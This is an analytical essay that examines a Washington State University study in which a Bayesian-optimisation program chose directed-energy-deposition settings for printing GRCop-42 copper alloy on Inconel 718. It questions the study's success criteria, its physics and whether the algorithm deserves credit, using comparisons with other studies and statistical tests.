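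### How far to trust the rule

The shortcut leaves out the experimenter's freedom to change plans after each later result, so it tends to undervalue future experiments somewhat. It leaves out nothing for the last two choices in a search, where Jiang and colleagues show that it matches the ideal rule.

They also proved that no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the successes that the ideal rule would find. Their proof uses a hypothetical case in which a small hidden set of candidates encodes the location of a large group of successes, and a searcher is very unlikely to find that set. Good printer settings are surely not so well hidden, but the result means that the case for the algorithm's rule has to rest on how it performs in practice.

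That performance depends on the surrogate model, because the rule uses the model's estimates to plan several steps ahead. Jiang and colleagues, who call this looking ahead "nonmyopia", warn that "If the model is wrong, nonmyopia might hurt." Their own models started with one known success and then had hundreds of results to learn from. The WSU model started with 37 failures in a five-dimensional space and received at most ten new results at each power. With so little data, its estimates must have been rough, and a plan based on them would be too.

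### Choosing two at a time

The formula scores configurations individually, but the team printed two in each round. Fadhel and colleagues describe this as a compromise between printing one at a time, which lets each result inform the next choice, and printing larger batches, which tests more configurations in the same time. With a budget of ten configurations, printing in pairs allows five informed decisions instead of ten.

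The paper also leaves out how the program put each pair together. Its pseudocode calls for the batch that maximizes "the overall utility", but the equations pick a single configuration. Taking the two highest-scoring configurations would be simplest but often wasteful, because they would probably be next to each other on the grid, and two such prints would nearly always succeed or fail together.

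Scoring every possible pair jointly would avoid this, but 102 million configurations form about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, and each pair has four possible outcomes. In a 2018 paper that the WSU team cites, Jiang and colleagues offer two practical alternatives. In the first, the program picks one configuration by the usual rule, assumes a result for it, updates the model and picks the next. They tried several kinds of assumed result, and assuming failure nearly always worked best. Assuming failure lowers the estimated chance of success around the first pick, which pushes the second pick elsewhere, while assuming success raises it and draws the second pick close to the first.

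The second alternative keeps the first pick and then chooses the configuration that adds most to the pair's joint score, averaged over the possible results. This method takes more computing, but it generally found more successes in tests, especially with large batches. A batch of two has only four possible outcomes, so the average can be calculated exactly.

Either method would have worked well enough for the WSU team, and choosing configurations in pairs probably made the search only slightly less effective. Jiang and colleagues proved that in bad cases the loss from batching grows in proportion to batch size, but in their drug searches the better of the two methods did as well with batches of five as with single trials. Each of those searches had 500 trials, however, and a wasted print matters more in a search with only ten.

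### Limits set by the experts

Even with the shortcut, choosing from a long list of candidates is slow. Nguyen and colleagues consider the rule impractical in very large spaces, and they trained a small neural network to imitate its choices with a fraction of the computation. Their largest problem had 6.7 million candidates, and the full WSU grid has 15 times as many at each laser power.

Fadhel and colleagues shortened the list with the help of the materials scientists, who set hard limits on the range of each setting and supplied checks for physical feasibility. The paper does not list the checks, but the balance of powder against volume would be a natural one. A model that learns only from successes and failures might need dozens of ruined prints to learn a rule like this, which can be written in one line of code. The team had ten prints at each power, too few to learn the rule that way.

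The paper calls this pruning "sound", which would mean that it removed only configurations that could not have worked. Jiang and colleagues use a form of pruning that fits that term. Their program calculates each candidate's highest possible score and drops the candidate only if another is certain to score higher, so the pruning cannot change which candidate is chosen. In the 2017 drug searches, it removed about 93 percent of the candidates at each step and cut the running time from about a day to about an hour.

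Expert limits offer no such guarantee. They are only as good as the experts' knowledge of the process, and these experts had chosen 37 configurations that failed. Fadhel and colleagues describe the high scan speeds of the successful prints as surprising. Three of the six successes used 1,600 millimetres per minute, the fastest speed on the grid, so there may well be working configurations beyond that limit. The limits were almost certainly still worth having, but they made the search smaller at some risk of excluding configurations that work.

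### One search or four

Laser power is not among the five settings in BEAM's search space, and Fadhel and colleagues do not say whether BEAM used the results from one power when searching at the next. They also do not give the laser powers used in the 37 early failures.

If the team started afresh at each power, every search began with only those failures, and the success at 950 watts did not inform the search at 700. If it pooled the results, the search at 700 watts could build on that success, but the model would have treated results at the two powers as equivalent, although the same five settings deliver about a quarter less energy to each millimetre of track at 700 watts. A more careful design would have made power a sixth setting, so that in the search at 600 watts, a result at 700 counted for more than a result at 950.

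The published configurations suggest that some information from 700 watts carried over to the search at 600. One successful configuration at 600 watts shares four values with the successful one at 700, and a search based only on failures would have had no basis for returning to those values.

Pooled results could explain a 600-watt configuration near the 700-watt success, but they do not easily explain why four settings match exactly. On the full grid, hundreds of thousands of configurations are closer to the 700-watt success than the one the team printed at 600 watts, and very few of them share four values with it. The feed rate that worked at 500 watts is not on the grid. Either the program chose from a list of candidates that the paper does not describe, or someone in the laboratory adjusted its suggestions by hand.

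## The experiments and the six settings that worked

The team printed each pair of configurations that BEAM chose as two small metal samples, using its 1,000-watt FormAlloy machine. Each build started from a plate of 316L stainless steel, 100 by 150 millimetres and 2.5 millimetres thick. The machine laid down Inconel 718 to the thickness set in the configuration, then GRCop-42 on top. According to Fadhel and colleagues, the grains of both powders measured between 15 and 53 micrometres.

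The search started from the materials group's 37 failures. The team had a budget of ten experiments at each of the four laser powers and never had to extend it. WSU Insider reports six successes "within a total budget of 40 experiments", but neither the release nor the paper says that the team ran all 40. If the team stopped at each power soon after its first success, the true number is much lower. The results require at least ten experiments, with one pair each at 950, 700 and 500 watts and two pairs at 600, where three configurations worked.

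### Pillars, beads and solid blocks

The failed prints look much alike in the paper's photographs. Early samples came out as clusters of long, thin pillars instead of solid blocks, and they fell apart when the team tried to machine them. In later failures, the pillars were thicker and ended in large beads on the top surface. The beads were a warning sign because they would keep growing upwards into columns. Another group of blocks was taller, and columns began only partway up. When the team tried to print larger versions of these blocks, the thick pillars came back.

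Fadhel and colleagues do not explain the pillars. A likely cause is that small differences in height reinforce themselves. Heat can escape from a narrow pillar only downwards, so its tip stays hot and more powder sticks to it, while the gaps around it stay too cold for grains to stick. Surface tension would also contribute by pulling molten metal into a ball where it does not spread over the metal below.

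The team printed test blocks to see whether the machine could fill a larger area with a given configuration. If a block was sound, the team used the same configuration to print cylinders of the kind it would need for mechanical tests. Machining off the cylinders' rough outer shell revealed a solid interior with "minimal defects", in the paper's words. The photographs of this sequence all show prints made at 700 watts.

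### The six settings

The paper lists the six configurations that worked. The last column below gives the line energy, which is the power divided by the head's speed. At 500 watts, for example, the head moved at 250 millimetres per minute, or 4.17 millimetres per second, so the line energy was 500 / 4.17 = 120 joules per millimetre.

| Laser power (W) | Powder feed (rpm) | Gas flow (L/min) | Inconel thickness (presumably mm) | Scan speed (mm/min) | Layer height (mm) | Line energy (J/mm) |
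|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 0.17 | 7 | 6 | 750 | 0.20 | 76 |
| 700 | 0.20 | 7 | 3.8 | 1,600 | 0.11 | 26 |
| 600 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 1,600 | 0.49 | 22.5 |
| 600 | 0.40 | 7 | 5.4 | 1,550 | 0.17 | 23 |
| 600 | 0.20 | 7 | 7 | 1,600 | 0.11 | 22.5 |
| 500 | 0.075 | 7 | 4 | 250 | 0.30 | 120 |

The feed rate at 500 watts lies off the stated grid, and the gas flows in the table are also odd. Five of the six configurations have a gas flow of 7 litres per minute, although the grid allowed 15 values. If the six values were drawn at random, at least five would match about one time in 9,000. Either the gas flow matters a great deal, or most of the candidates had it at 7 to begin with, perhaps because that was the laboratory's usual value.

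The first 600-watt configuration is also odd. It is at the upper limit of four of the five ranges and one step below the limit of the fifth, which puts it almost at a corner of the search space. A model that favours configurations far from known failures would tend to pick a corner like this, but a person might also have picked it to see what happened.

The corner configuration, which builds thick layers at full speed, is also the hardest of the six to reconcile with the physics. Heating copper from room temperature and melting it takes about 5.4 joules per cubic millimetre. If the tracks are 1 millimetre apart, the widest spacing the team allowed, melting the new metal takes about 71 watts in this configuration, compared with 7 in the 500-watt one, 14 in the 950-watt one and between 16 and 24 in the other three. At the absorptivities measured for pure copper, a 600-watt beam delivers about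 42 watts to liquid metal and up to 190 to fine powder. The metal could therefore melt, but only if much of the beam's energy entered through the powder and conduction carried away less heat than usual. Closer tracks would reduce the power needed in proportion, but the paper doesn't give the spacing for individual prints.

Another laboratory could not use the table's settings directly on its own machine. Operators have to find by experiment how many grams per minute a feeder delivers at a given motor speed, according to *Additive Manufacturing of Bimetallic Structures*, a review by Bandyopadhyay, Zhang and Onuike from the same WSU department. The GRCop-42 paper gives only the motor speed. The part's volume gives a rough scale, since the print can have gained at most about 0.7 grams per minute at 500 watts. The review also warns that settings depend on the machine, and it lists DED prints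 of one common titanium alloy made at powers from 330 to 2,100 watts.

### Why line energy does not predict success

Line energy, the energy delivered to each millimetre of track, varies by a factor of five across the six configurations and is highest at 500 watts, the lowest power. It was more than 1.5 times as high at 500 watts as at 950 watts because the head moved at a third of the speed. The layers were also thicker at 500 watts, so both configurations used about the same energy per cubic millimetre of the part.

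Two other groups have published DED results for GRCop-42 that can be used to calculate line energies. Preis, Wang and colleagues at Oregon State University deposited six layers of the alloy on Inconel 625, a relative of Inconel 718, using four laser powers at a constant speed of 400 millimetres per minute (*Effect of laser power and deposition sequence on microstructure*, 2024). Liu, Han and colleagues in China printed on a thick steel plate at 900 millimetres per minute with a much stronger and wider beam (*Preparation of GRCop-42 Cu Alloy by Laser-Directed Energy Deposition*, 2025).

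| Study | Laser power (W) | Line energy (J/mm) | Power per mm of beam width (W) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preis and colleagues | 200 | 30 | 222 | Poor fusion above the first layer |
| Preis and colleagues | 400 | 60 | 444 | Layers fused, cracks near the Inconel |
| Preis and colleagues | 600 | 90 | 667 | Layers fused, cracks near the Inconel |
| Preis and colleagues | 800 | 120 | 889 | No cracks |
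| Liu and colleagues | 1,500 | 100 | 469 | Poor fusion between layers, 98.5% dense |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,000 | 133 | 625 | 99.7% dense |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,500 | 167 | 781 | Gas pores, 96.2% dense |

Line energy is a poor predictor of print quality. Preis and colleagues found 30 joules per millimetre too little at 200 watts, while the WSU team succeeded with 26 at 700 watts. Liu and colleagues used 100 joules per millimetre at 1,500 watts and still found layers that merely stuck together. Tensile specimens from that print stretched 4 percent before breaking, compared with 25 percent for those printed at 2,000 watts.

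The reason is probably that heat moves through the alloy so quickly. Preis and colleagues give a thermal diffusivity of 80 square millimetres per second for GRCop-42 and 2.9 for Inconel 625. Heat therefore spreads across a millimetre of GRCop-42 in roughly a hundredth of a second, during which even the fastest WSU head moves only a third of a millimetre. According to the Rosenthal equation, the temperature rise in GRCop-42 half a millimetre to the side of the beam is only 7 percent lower at a head speed of 1,600 millimetres per minute than at 250. In Inconel 625 it is 86 percent lower.

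Line energy is a natural measure for metals that conduct heat slowly. *Ripple formation and its effect on the multi-scale microstructure* (2021), a study of DED in 316L stainless steel, reports it for every sample, including one made at 487.5 watts and 74 joules per millimetre. The researchers also capped the scan speed at about 510 millimetres per minute to make sure the steel melted properly. Four of the six WSU configurations ran more than three times as fast on a metal that is harder to melt. That seems less strange if scanning faster only slightly reduces the heat in a copper melt pool.

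With an almost stationary source, the temperature under the beam should depend mainly on the absorbed power divided by the beam's width. Preis and colleagues focused their lasers to a spot 0.9 millimetres across, and Liu and colleagues used one of 3.2 millimetres. In the table, power per millimetre of width sorts the results better than line energy does, with good fusion starting somewhere around 450 to 600 watts per millimetre. Seven prints from two machines are weak evidence for a threshold, but they suggest how a 500-watt laser with a spot about a millimetre wide or less could do well what a 1,500-watt laser did badly. Fadhel and colleagues do not give their laser's spot width.

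Slowing the print head would still have helped at 500 watts in other ways. A slower head can work with less powder, so less of the absorbed heat goes into melting new metal. It also gives the block more time to warm up as it grows.

### High speed and thin layers

Fadhel and colleagues conclude from their table that the key to solid parts was combining a very high scan speed with thinner layers than normal. They suggest that others try this with different alloys.

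Whether a speed is high or a layer is thin depends on normal practice. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tabulate published DED settings for a titanium alloy, alone or combined with other metals. The speeds range from 300 to 1,200 millimetres per minute, and nearly all the layers are between 0.15 and 0.25 millimetres thick. The normal range for copper may be different, but these settings come partly from the WSU group's own earlier work.

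By that standard, the lesson fits the 700-watt configuration and one at 600 watts, which both use a speed of 1,600 and 0.11-millimetre layers. These two share four of their five settings, so they are almost one result. Another 600-watt configuration fits less well because, although it was fast, its 0.17-millimetre layers were ordinary. The remaining 600-watt configuration was just as fast, but its layers were about twice the usual thickness. At 950 watts, both speed and layer thickness were ordinary.

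The 500-watt configuration contradicts the lesson on both speed and layer thickness. It used a speed of 250 millimetres per minute, slower than any in the review's table, and 0.3-millimetre layers, thicker than any listed there. Someone with a 500-watt machine who followed the advice would start at the wrong end of the range for both settings.

Four of the six successful prints were fast, but determining whether speed helped would require comparing them with the failed prints, whose settings are unpublished. If the team ran most of its trials near the maximum speed, most successes would be fast even if speed made no difference. The balance between powder and volume is a better candidate for a common factor, since it holds for all six, including the slow one and the one with thick layers.

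### What the Inconel base may do

All six configurations have at least 3.8 millimetres of Inconel under the copper alloy, although the grid went down to zero. This is only weak evidence that the thickness mattered, because six random draws from the grid would all be at least that thick about 6 percent of the time. Fadhel and colleagues do not explain why they included thickness among the settings. They present the pairing as useful in itself, since engineers want to coat nickel-alloy engine parts with GRCop-42. There is reason to think the base also made the printing easier.

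One effect of the Inconel layer is to slow the flow of heat from the copper to the plate. Suppose that 100 watts flow down from the copper through one square centimetre of Inconel, which has a conductivity of 20 watts per metre per degree. By the formula for the temperature difference across a chamber wall, a layer 4 millimetres thick keeps the copper about 200 degrees hotter than the plate, and a layer of 10 millimetres keeps it about 500 degrees hotter. With 4 millimetres of GRCop-42 instead, the difference would be 12 degrees. A hotter block needs less power to melt at the surface. Stainless steel conducts heat nearly as badly as Inconel, so the effect comes more from adding several millimetres to a thin plate than from the choice of metal. This calculation ignores the heat that the real blocks also lost through their sides.

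Preis and colleagues found direct evidence that the metal underneath affects bonding. At 200 and 400 watts, their first layer of GRCop-42 bonded to Inconel, but Inconel deposited on GRCop-42 at the same powers did not stick at all, because the copper alloy conducted the heat away. At 200 watts, the Inconel helped only the first layer of GRCop-42. The layers above, which the laser had to melt onto the copper alloy, fused poorly. The WSU blocks whose columns began only partway up may have failed for the same reason.

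The base may also have given the copper a better surface to bond to. Nickel and copper dissolve in each other in any proportion, and a review by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues cites an earlier experiment in which GRCop-84, the older NASA alloy, bonded well to Inconel 718. The WSU group therefore had good reason to expect the joint to hold. Nickel is not essential, though. The same review describes copper deposited directly onto tool steel with a bond strength of 673 megapascals, and Liu and colleagues printed GRCop-42 on stainless steel without a nickel alloy between them.

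The laser melts some of the Inconel along with the first copper, so the two metals mix. The alloys also contain other elements besides copper and nickel, and Preis and colleagues found that the liquids separate, like oil and water, over most of the range of mixtures. The copper-poor liquid freezes into islands five to six times as hard as GRCop-42. These islands cracked in the samples made at 400 and 600 watts but not at 800, where more Inconel had melted and made them less brittle. But the extra Inconel also lowers the conductivity. As little as 3 percent nickel by weight halves the conductivity of copper.

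The results for Inconel 718 itself are somewhat better. Iams, Lienert and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Deposition Sequence on Microstructural Formation*, joined it to GRCop-42 by DED in both orders. With the nickel alloy at the bottom, as in the WSU prints, nickel and iron mixed into the copper alloy, and particles of other compounds formed near the joint instead of the expected Cr2Nb. Cr2Nb did form when the copper alloy was at the bottom. Preis and colleagues, who describe the same experiments, note that the joints contained islands but no reported cracks. Fadhel and colleagues saw a smooth, defect-free transition in the one cross-section they show, from a 700-watt print.

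How much the Inconel base contributed to the six successes can only be inferred so far. Reprinting one of the six without the base would separate its effect from that of the other settings. Printing a much taller block would show whether the copper still fuses far above the base.

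## What counted as a successful print

BEAM needed a 1 or a 0 for every configuration the team printed, so the claim of six successes depends on what the materials scientists accepted as a 1. "Printed successfully" could mean that a part holds together, contains almost no pores, is as strong and conductive as an engine needs, or survives in a firing engine. Fadhel and colleagues document that prints made at one laser power held together. They offer some visual evidence that the metal was dense, but give no figures for porosity, strength or conductivity and report no engine test.

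### How the team judged its prints

The team's mathematical objective sets no minimum density or strength. Elsewhere, Fadhel and colleagues define an experiment as a print followed by an analysis of its microstructure and mechanical properties, which would be a demanding standard. Their schedule makes it unlikely that every sample went through this. They estimate that the full analysis, with electron microscopy, X-ray diffraction and mechanical tests, takes one to four weeks per sample. With the full budget of 40 experiments, the team had only four or five days for each pair. Even five pairs, the fewest that could have produced the six successes, would have needed 5 to 20 weeks of analysis. WSU Insider reports a shorter time, writing that detailed analysis can take days.

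Most of the labels therefore probably came from looking at the samples and trying to machine them. Those checks are enough to identify a failure such as a cluster of loose pillars, which is obvious without an electron microscope, but they are less reliable for confirming a success, because a part can look solid and still be weak.

Machining is a fair test of whether a part holds together, because a cutting tool pushes hard on the metal. But the only successful prints shown in the paper were made at 700 watts. The other five configurations appear only in a table. The university's release includes a picture of a successful print, but the caption doesn't give the laser power.

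Fadhel and colleagues also do not report how often each configuration worked. At 700 watts they made at least a block and a cylinder, but they do not report printing the same part several times. Powder flow and plate temperature vary a little between builds, so a configuration near the boundary between success and failure might work in one build and fail in another. The paper lists "minimal variation between builds" among the commercial advantages of low laser power but gives no data on repeated builds.

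### Density

The paper's abstract describes the outputs as "defect-free", while its results section describes the inside of the machined cylinder as solid with "minimal defects". The second phrase is safer to rely on because it comes from the passage about what the team saw. Neither means much unless the reader knows how the team looked for defects and how small a defect that method could detect.

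The team also wrote a companion article, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Approach to Accelerate Discovery of Directed Energy Deposition of GRCop-42*, for the manufacturing journal *Virtual and Physical Prototyping*. Its abstract repeats the phrase "defect-free" but gives no measurements. It also reports that the results came "within weeks", while the conference paper gives three months.

Porosity can be measured from photographs of polished metal. In *Investigation of Additive Manufactured GRCop-42 Alloy Developed by Directed Energy Deposition Methods*, a study by South Dakota State University and NASA, Landes, Suresh and colleagues (2020) examined two batches of DED material. One batch had gone through hot isostatic pressing (HIP), in which a furnace heats a part under high gas pressure to close its pores. The researchers cut eight pieces about 7 millimetres square from each batch, polished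 them to a mirror finish and photographed them at 1,200 times magnification. Software then turned every pixel black or white, and the black share of the image gave the porosity.

Average porosity was 0.022 percent without HIP and 0.054 percent with it. Oddly, every treated piece was more porous than every untreated one. The two sets came from separate batches, so HIP may not be the reason, and both figures are tiny. The typical pore was 5 to 13 micrometres across, and the largest, judging by its area, was about 80. Hardly any of these would be visible to the naked eye on a machined cylinder. Landes and colleagues caution that the pieces mostly show the centre of the laser's path and the bonds between stacked layers. They are a poorer guide to how well tracks fuse side by side, and the WSU blocks had to fuse in that direction too.

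Small differences in density can matter a lot. In the DED prints by Liu and colleagues, metal that was about 1 percentage point less dense stretched only a sixth as far before breaking. A photograph of a machined surface could easily fail to show such a difference.

A print can still be useful if it has some pores. The L-PBF material that Gradl and colleagues developed at NASA was at least 99.2 percent dense before HIP, and they relied on HIP to close most of the remaining pores. HIP can close sealed pores but not pores open to the surface, because the gas flows into those. The WSU prints might therefore be good after HIP even if they contain about one percent of small, sealed pores. Fadhel and colleagues do not report using HIP on them.

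### Strength

Landes and colleagues also pulled ten specimens of the HIP-treated metal until they broke. The five pulled along the printed layers had an average tensile strength of 297 megapascals and stretched about 26 percent. The five pulled across the layers averaged 284 megapascals and 19 percent, and all broke between layers. The bond between layers was evidently the weakest part, even though the metal had almost no pores.

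The DED metal was roughly a fifth weaker than NASA's L-PBF metal, which reached about 359 megapascals after HIP. An earlier NASA study that Landes and colleagues cite found 339 to 356 megapascals in 20 specimens. Landes and colleagues thought better printing parameters might close some of the gap.

| Property | L-PBF (Gradl and colleagues) | DED (Landes and colleagues) | DED (Fadhel and colleagues) |
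|---|---|---|---|
| Density before HIP | At least 99.2% | About 99.98% | No figure |
| Tensile strength after HIP | About 359 MPa | 284–297 MPa | No figure |
| Stretch before breaking | 32% | 19–26% | No figure |
| Engine firing | 168 starts | None reported | None reported |

The strengths in the table are for room temperature, although GRCop-42 is designed to stay strong when hot. The table omits conductivity because, according to Preis and colleagues in 2024, nobody had yet published a study of it for GRCop-42 printed by powder DED. Like other groups, the WSU team has no conductivity figure, even though conductivity is the main reason to use a copper alloy.

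### Why the figures do not carry over

A solid WSU print may not have about the same properties as the NASA or South Dakota metal, even though the composition is the same. In *GRCop-42*, Demeneghi, Gradl and colleagues compared the surfaces, internal defects, microstructure, strength and fracture of specimens made by L-PBF and DED, and found that the properties varied significantly between the two processes. They concluded that engineers have to characterize each process separately, at the specific parameters they intend to use.

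Much of the alloy's strength depends on how fast it froze, which affects the size of both the copper grains and the Cr2Nb particles. Slower cooling probably explains the coarse grains in Mahtabi and colleagues' DED metal. The particles may be less of a problem. According to Preis and colleagues, another study by the South Dakota group found particles of similar size in both kinds of print. But the group made its DED walls at 1,300 to 1,375 watts, so the finding may not hold at 500 watts.

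The Rosenthal equation gives a rough idea. Directly behind a moving point source, the metal passes through its melting point at a cooling rate of

2πkv(T_melt − T₀)² / P,

where k is the conductivity, v the scan speed, T₀ the temperature of the block and P the absorbed power. For a given block temperature and absorbed share of the beam, the rate is inversely proportional to line energy. Line energy is a poor guide to whether copper will melt, but it does help to determine how fast the metal freezes.

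Suppose that the alloy absorbs 30 percent of the beam, which is near the top of the likely range:

| Configuration | Cooling rate, cold block | Cooling rate, block at 700 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 700 watts, 1,600 mm/min | About 300,000 degrees per second | About 39,000 degrees per second |
| 500 watts, 250 mm/min | About 65,000 degrees per second | About 8,500 degrees per second |

The 700-watt print exceeds Ellis's minimum cooling rate for fine particles, 10,000 degrees per second, even on a very hot block, but the 500-watt print may not. A small block could become very hot because the WSU laser did not wait between passes. These estimates are crude because they treat the beam as a point, but the difference between the two configurations is probably real. The 700-watt cylinder in the photographs is therefore a poor substitute for the 500-watt print, which drew the attention.

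The shape of the part also matters. Rocket chambers have thin walls between the flame and the cooling channels, and Demeneghi, Gradl and Hazeli (2022), in *Size Effects on Laser Powder Bed Fusion*, warn that results from standard test specimens cannot be extrapolated to such walls. Pores and rough surfaces do more harm in a thin wall because they take up a larger share of it.

*Directed energy deposition GRCop-42 copper alloy*, by Demeneghi, Barnes and colleagues, tested DED walls of different thicknesses. According to Preis and colleagues, thicker walls stretched further before breaking, but the difference disappeared once the researchers polished the specimens. The rough surface therefore caused the difference, not the metal inside. The WSU team removed the rough surface of its cylinders before judging them, which is reasonable for a test specimen but much harder to do inside a narrow cooling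 channel.

### Where the copper alloy meets the Inconel

Fadhel and colleagues published only one cross-section, and its smooth transition between GRCop-42 and Inconel 718 suggests that the two metals bonded well. It also suggests that they mixed, which would impede heat flow.

Researchers at the University of Nottingham joined the same two alloys by L-PBF. Their machine had a 1,000-watt infrared laser and could place different powders in different parts of a layer. Their paper, *Effect of Interface Orientation in Laser Powder Bed Fusion*, reports that the order of deposition affects the defects and compounds that form at a horizontal joint. According to 3D Printing Industry, printing Inconel on GRCop-42 left gaps and unmelted Inconel particles because the copper alloy drew the heat away. More laser power in the first few Inconel layers reduced the problem. Printing GRCop-42 on Inconel, as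 the WSU team did, left no such gaps, but the alloys mixed considerably.

The Nottingham team also varied the angle of the joint. With vertical and slanted joints, the result depended on the direction the machine spread its powder, and some joints had pores where the machine had spread the powder unevenly. DED has no spreading step, so this part of the study has little bearing on the WSU prints.

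The findings about mixing are more relevant, because other researchers have seen similar results in DED. The Nottingham team found signs of a chromium-rich phase in the copper just above the joint. Iams and colleagues made DED joints in the same order, and in these a chromium-rich phase and a compound of niobium with chromium, nickel and iron replaced the Cr2Nb. The copper alloy near the joint is therefore likely to differ from ordinary GRCop-42 in strength as well as conductivity.

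Preis and colleagues measured the loss of thermal conductivity directly. They heated tiny spots on a polished joint with one laser and tracked the surface temperature with another, repeating this every half millimetre from the Inconel 625 into the copper alloy. They used 275 watts per metre per degree as the normal value for printed GRCop-42. Neither their 400-watt nor their 800-watt print reached that value, and in the 800-watt print the conductivity was still low 1.5 millimetres above the joint.

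The 400-watt print conducted better at every distance where a comparison was possible, because the weaker beam had melted less Inconel. This could be an advantage of printing at low power, but cracks appeared at both 400 and 600 watts. Two of the WSU team's four powers, 500 and 600 watts, fall within that range, but the published cross-section is from 700 watts. Inconel 718 may crack less readily than Inconel 625, and a different beam would melt a different amount of it.

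Published studies disagree about whether printed joints between GRCop alloys and Inconel crack. Preis and colleagues list several studies that found no cracks and two that did, with NASA reports in both groups. They checked their own best joint for defects with an X-ray scan at a resolution of 2.6 micrometres. Compared with such a scan, a single photograph of a cut surface is weak evidence that a joint has no defects.

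How much the joint matters depends on the part. A millimetre or two of contaminated metal at the bottom may not matter in a thick block of GRCop-42, but it could make up most of the thin coatings that Fadhel and colleagues have in mind for jet engines. In a rocket chamber, if nickel halved the conductivity, the temperature difference across a millimetre of wall would double from about 150 degrees to about 300, so one side could be too hot even if the part were dense, strong and free of cracks.

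### Firing an engine

A chamber liner has to withstand heat, pressure and repeated strain at once, so engineers eventually test it by burning propellant in it. One of the L-PBF liners that Gradl and colleagues tested went through 168 starts and more than 7,400 seconds of firing. Each start strains the wall again, whereas a tensile test strains the metal only once, so the number of starts matters as much as the total firing time.

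Joints between GRCop and Inconel have also been tested in engines. Landes and colleagues describe a chamber that NASA fired in 2019, with a liner of the older alloy GRCop-84 made by L-PBF and a jacket of Inconel 625 added by DED. The WSU team printed in the opposite order, depositing the copper alloy on the nickel alloy. This produces a different mixture at the joint, so the firing is weak evidence of how the team's prints would hold up. The Nottingham researchers, who printed in both orders, still call for tensile and fatigue tests to find out how their joints would perform under repeated heating and cooling.

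## How much of the success was due to the AI, and whether it would carry over

The university's announcement credits artificial intelligence with finding the six configurations. Fadhel and colleagues support this by comparing BEAM's trials with those that the materials scientists had run earlier. In steps, the argument is:

1. The materials scientists chose 37 configurations, and all of them failed.
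2. BEAM chose configurations within a budget of 40, and six of them worked.
3. Nothing else that affects a print changed between the two sets of trials.
4. BEAM's choices therefore made the difference.

The paper never states that nothing else changed, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

### The case for the algorithm

The case for crediting the AI is stronger than the count of six successes to none suggests. The people who failed 37 times had long experience of joining metals by DED, and they could see how each print had gone wrong, whereas BEAM received only a 0 for each failed print. The search also moved from 950 watts down to 500 and found at least one success at every power, even though copper is harder to melt at lower power. Doppa told WSU Insider that he was "very surprised that we were able to do this so well."

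A materials scientist would probably not have tried some of the successful configurations. Four of the six use speeds at or next to the upper limit, and one lies almost at a corner of the search space. Experts tend to start from settings that worked for other metals and adjust them. If copper needs quite different settings, that habit could produce a long run of failures, and a program without it could do better even with a crude model. But choosing settings at random could also do better, so the lack of a random comparison matters a lot here.

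### How much luck could explain

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this uneven if the way of choosing made no difference. Suppose that the team ran all 40 trials, which makes 77 in total, with six successes. If the successes fell among the 77 at random, the chance that all six would land among BEAM's 40 is

C(40, 6) / C(77, 6) = 3,838,380 / 237,093,780 ≈ 0.016,

where C(n, 6) is the number of ways to pick six items from n. The chance that all six would land among the experts' 37 is about 0.010. Adding the two gives a two-sided p-value of 0.026, which is below the customary threshold of 0.05.

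Small changes in the counting move this figure a long way:

| Way of counting | Experts | BEAM | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 trials run | 0 of 37 | 6 of 40 | 0.026 |
| Only ten trials run, the fewest possible | 0 of 37 | 6 of 10 | 0.00002 |
| Two nearly identical successes counted as one | 0 of 37 | 5 of 39 | 0.055 |
| One early trial counted as a success | 1 of 37 | 6 of 40 | 0.11 |

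The test is also only a rough guide here, because it treats each trial as an independent draw with the same chance of success, while BEAM used earlier results to choose later trials. One success can lead the program to another with similar settings, as may have happened with the configurations at 700 and 600 watts that share four settings. The six successes are therefore weaker evidence than six independent ones would be.

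The team may have stopped at each power after the first success, which would tend to overstate the success rate because the count always ends with a success. If the true rate is 10 percent and an experimenter prints one sample at a time until one succeeds, the observed rate in a single search averages about 26 percent. Combining four searches reduces this bias but does not remove it.

The experts' record is biased in the opposite direction. The failed trials were, in the paper's words, "the starting point for this project". If one had worked, the materials scientists would have had less reason to ask computer scientists for help, and there might have been no comparison to make. A group with a 5 percent chance of success per trial would fail 37 times in a row about 15 percent of the time. Groups with such bad luck are the most likely to try something new, and their next 40 trials would usually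 go better whatever they tried.

Luck alone is still a poor explanation. At a 5 percent success rate, 40 independent trials would produce six or more successes only about 1.4 percent of the time. Something probably changed between the two sets of trials, but we cannot tell from the statistics what it was.

### Weeks or months, no success or little

The team's two papers describe the same work differently. The abstract of the companion article, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Approach to Accelerate Discovery of Directed Energy Deposition of GRCop-42*, reports four months of manual work with "little to no success", followed by good prints "within weeks". The published abstract by Fadhel and colleagues reports "several months" of manual work with "no success", followed by good prints within three months.

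Deshwal's website lists the conference paper by Fadhel and colleagues but uses the companion article's wording, so the two versions are probably drafts of one abstract. Both accounts of how long the work took could be true if the first good prints came within weeks and the whole campaign took three months.

The contrast between the experts and the algorithm is statistically significant only if all 37 early prints failed. If even one was good enough to count, the p-value rises to 0.11. In that case, the materials scientists would also have known roughly where to look when they set the limits of BEAM's search. The conference paper labels all 37 as failures but doesn't describe them individually.

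### What else may have changed

The materials scientists had presumably learned from months of failures before they set the limits of BEAM's search. Fadhel and colleagues count this expert knowledge among the project's main lessons and recommend using it wherever it is available.

The limits on the search could explain much of the success. All six successes fall within a narrow band in the balance between powder and volume, which contains about an eighth of the grid. Suppose that 2 percent of the whole grid works, that all of it lies in this band, and that the experts' checks kept the search inside the band. Then 16 percent of the remaining candidates would work, and 40 random picks would produce 6.4 successes on average. With ten picks at each power, the chance of at least one success at every power would be 46 percent. The 2 percent is invented, but the published results do not rule it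 out. But if the experts' own 37 trials already lay in the band, the limits cannot explain why BEAM did better.

Practice may also have helped. A powder-fed printer needs a well-aligned nozzle, a steady flow of powder and a clean plate, and the operators had at least 37 builds to improve all three. BEAM's trials all came later, so they benefited from whatever the operators had learned. A configuration that failed in an early build might have worked if printed again three months later, but the paper mentions no such repeats.

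The early trials may also have differed from BEAM's in ways unrelated to skill. Fadhel and colleagues say their machine lets users control four critical settings: laser power, scan speed, powder feed rate and gas flow. BEAM's search also varied the layer height and the thickness of the Inconel base. If the experts mostly adjusted those four settings and printed on a thin base or none, the thicker bases in BEAM's six successes might explain part of the improvement, because they keep the copper hotter.

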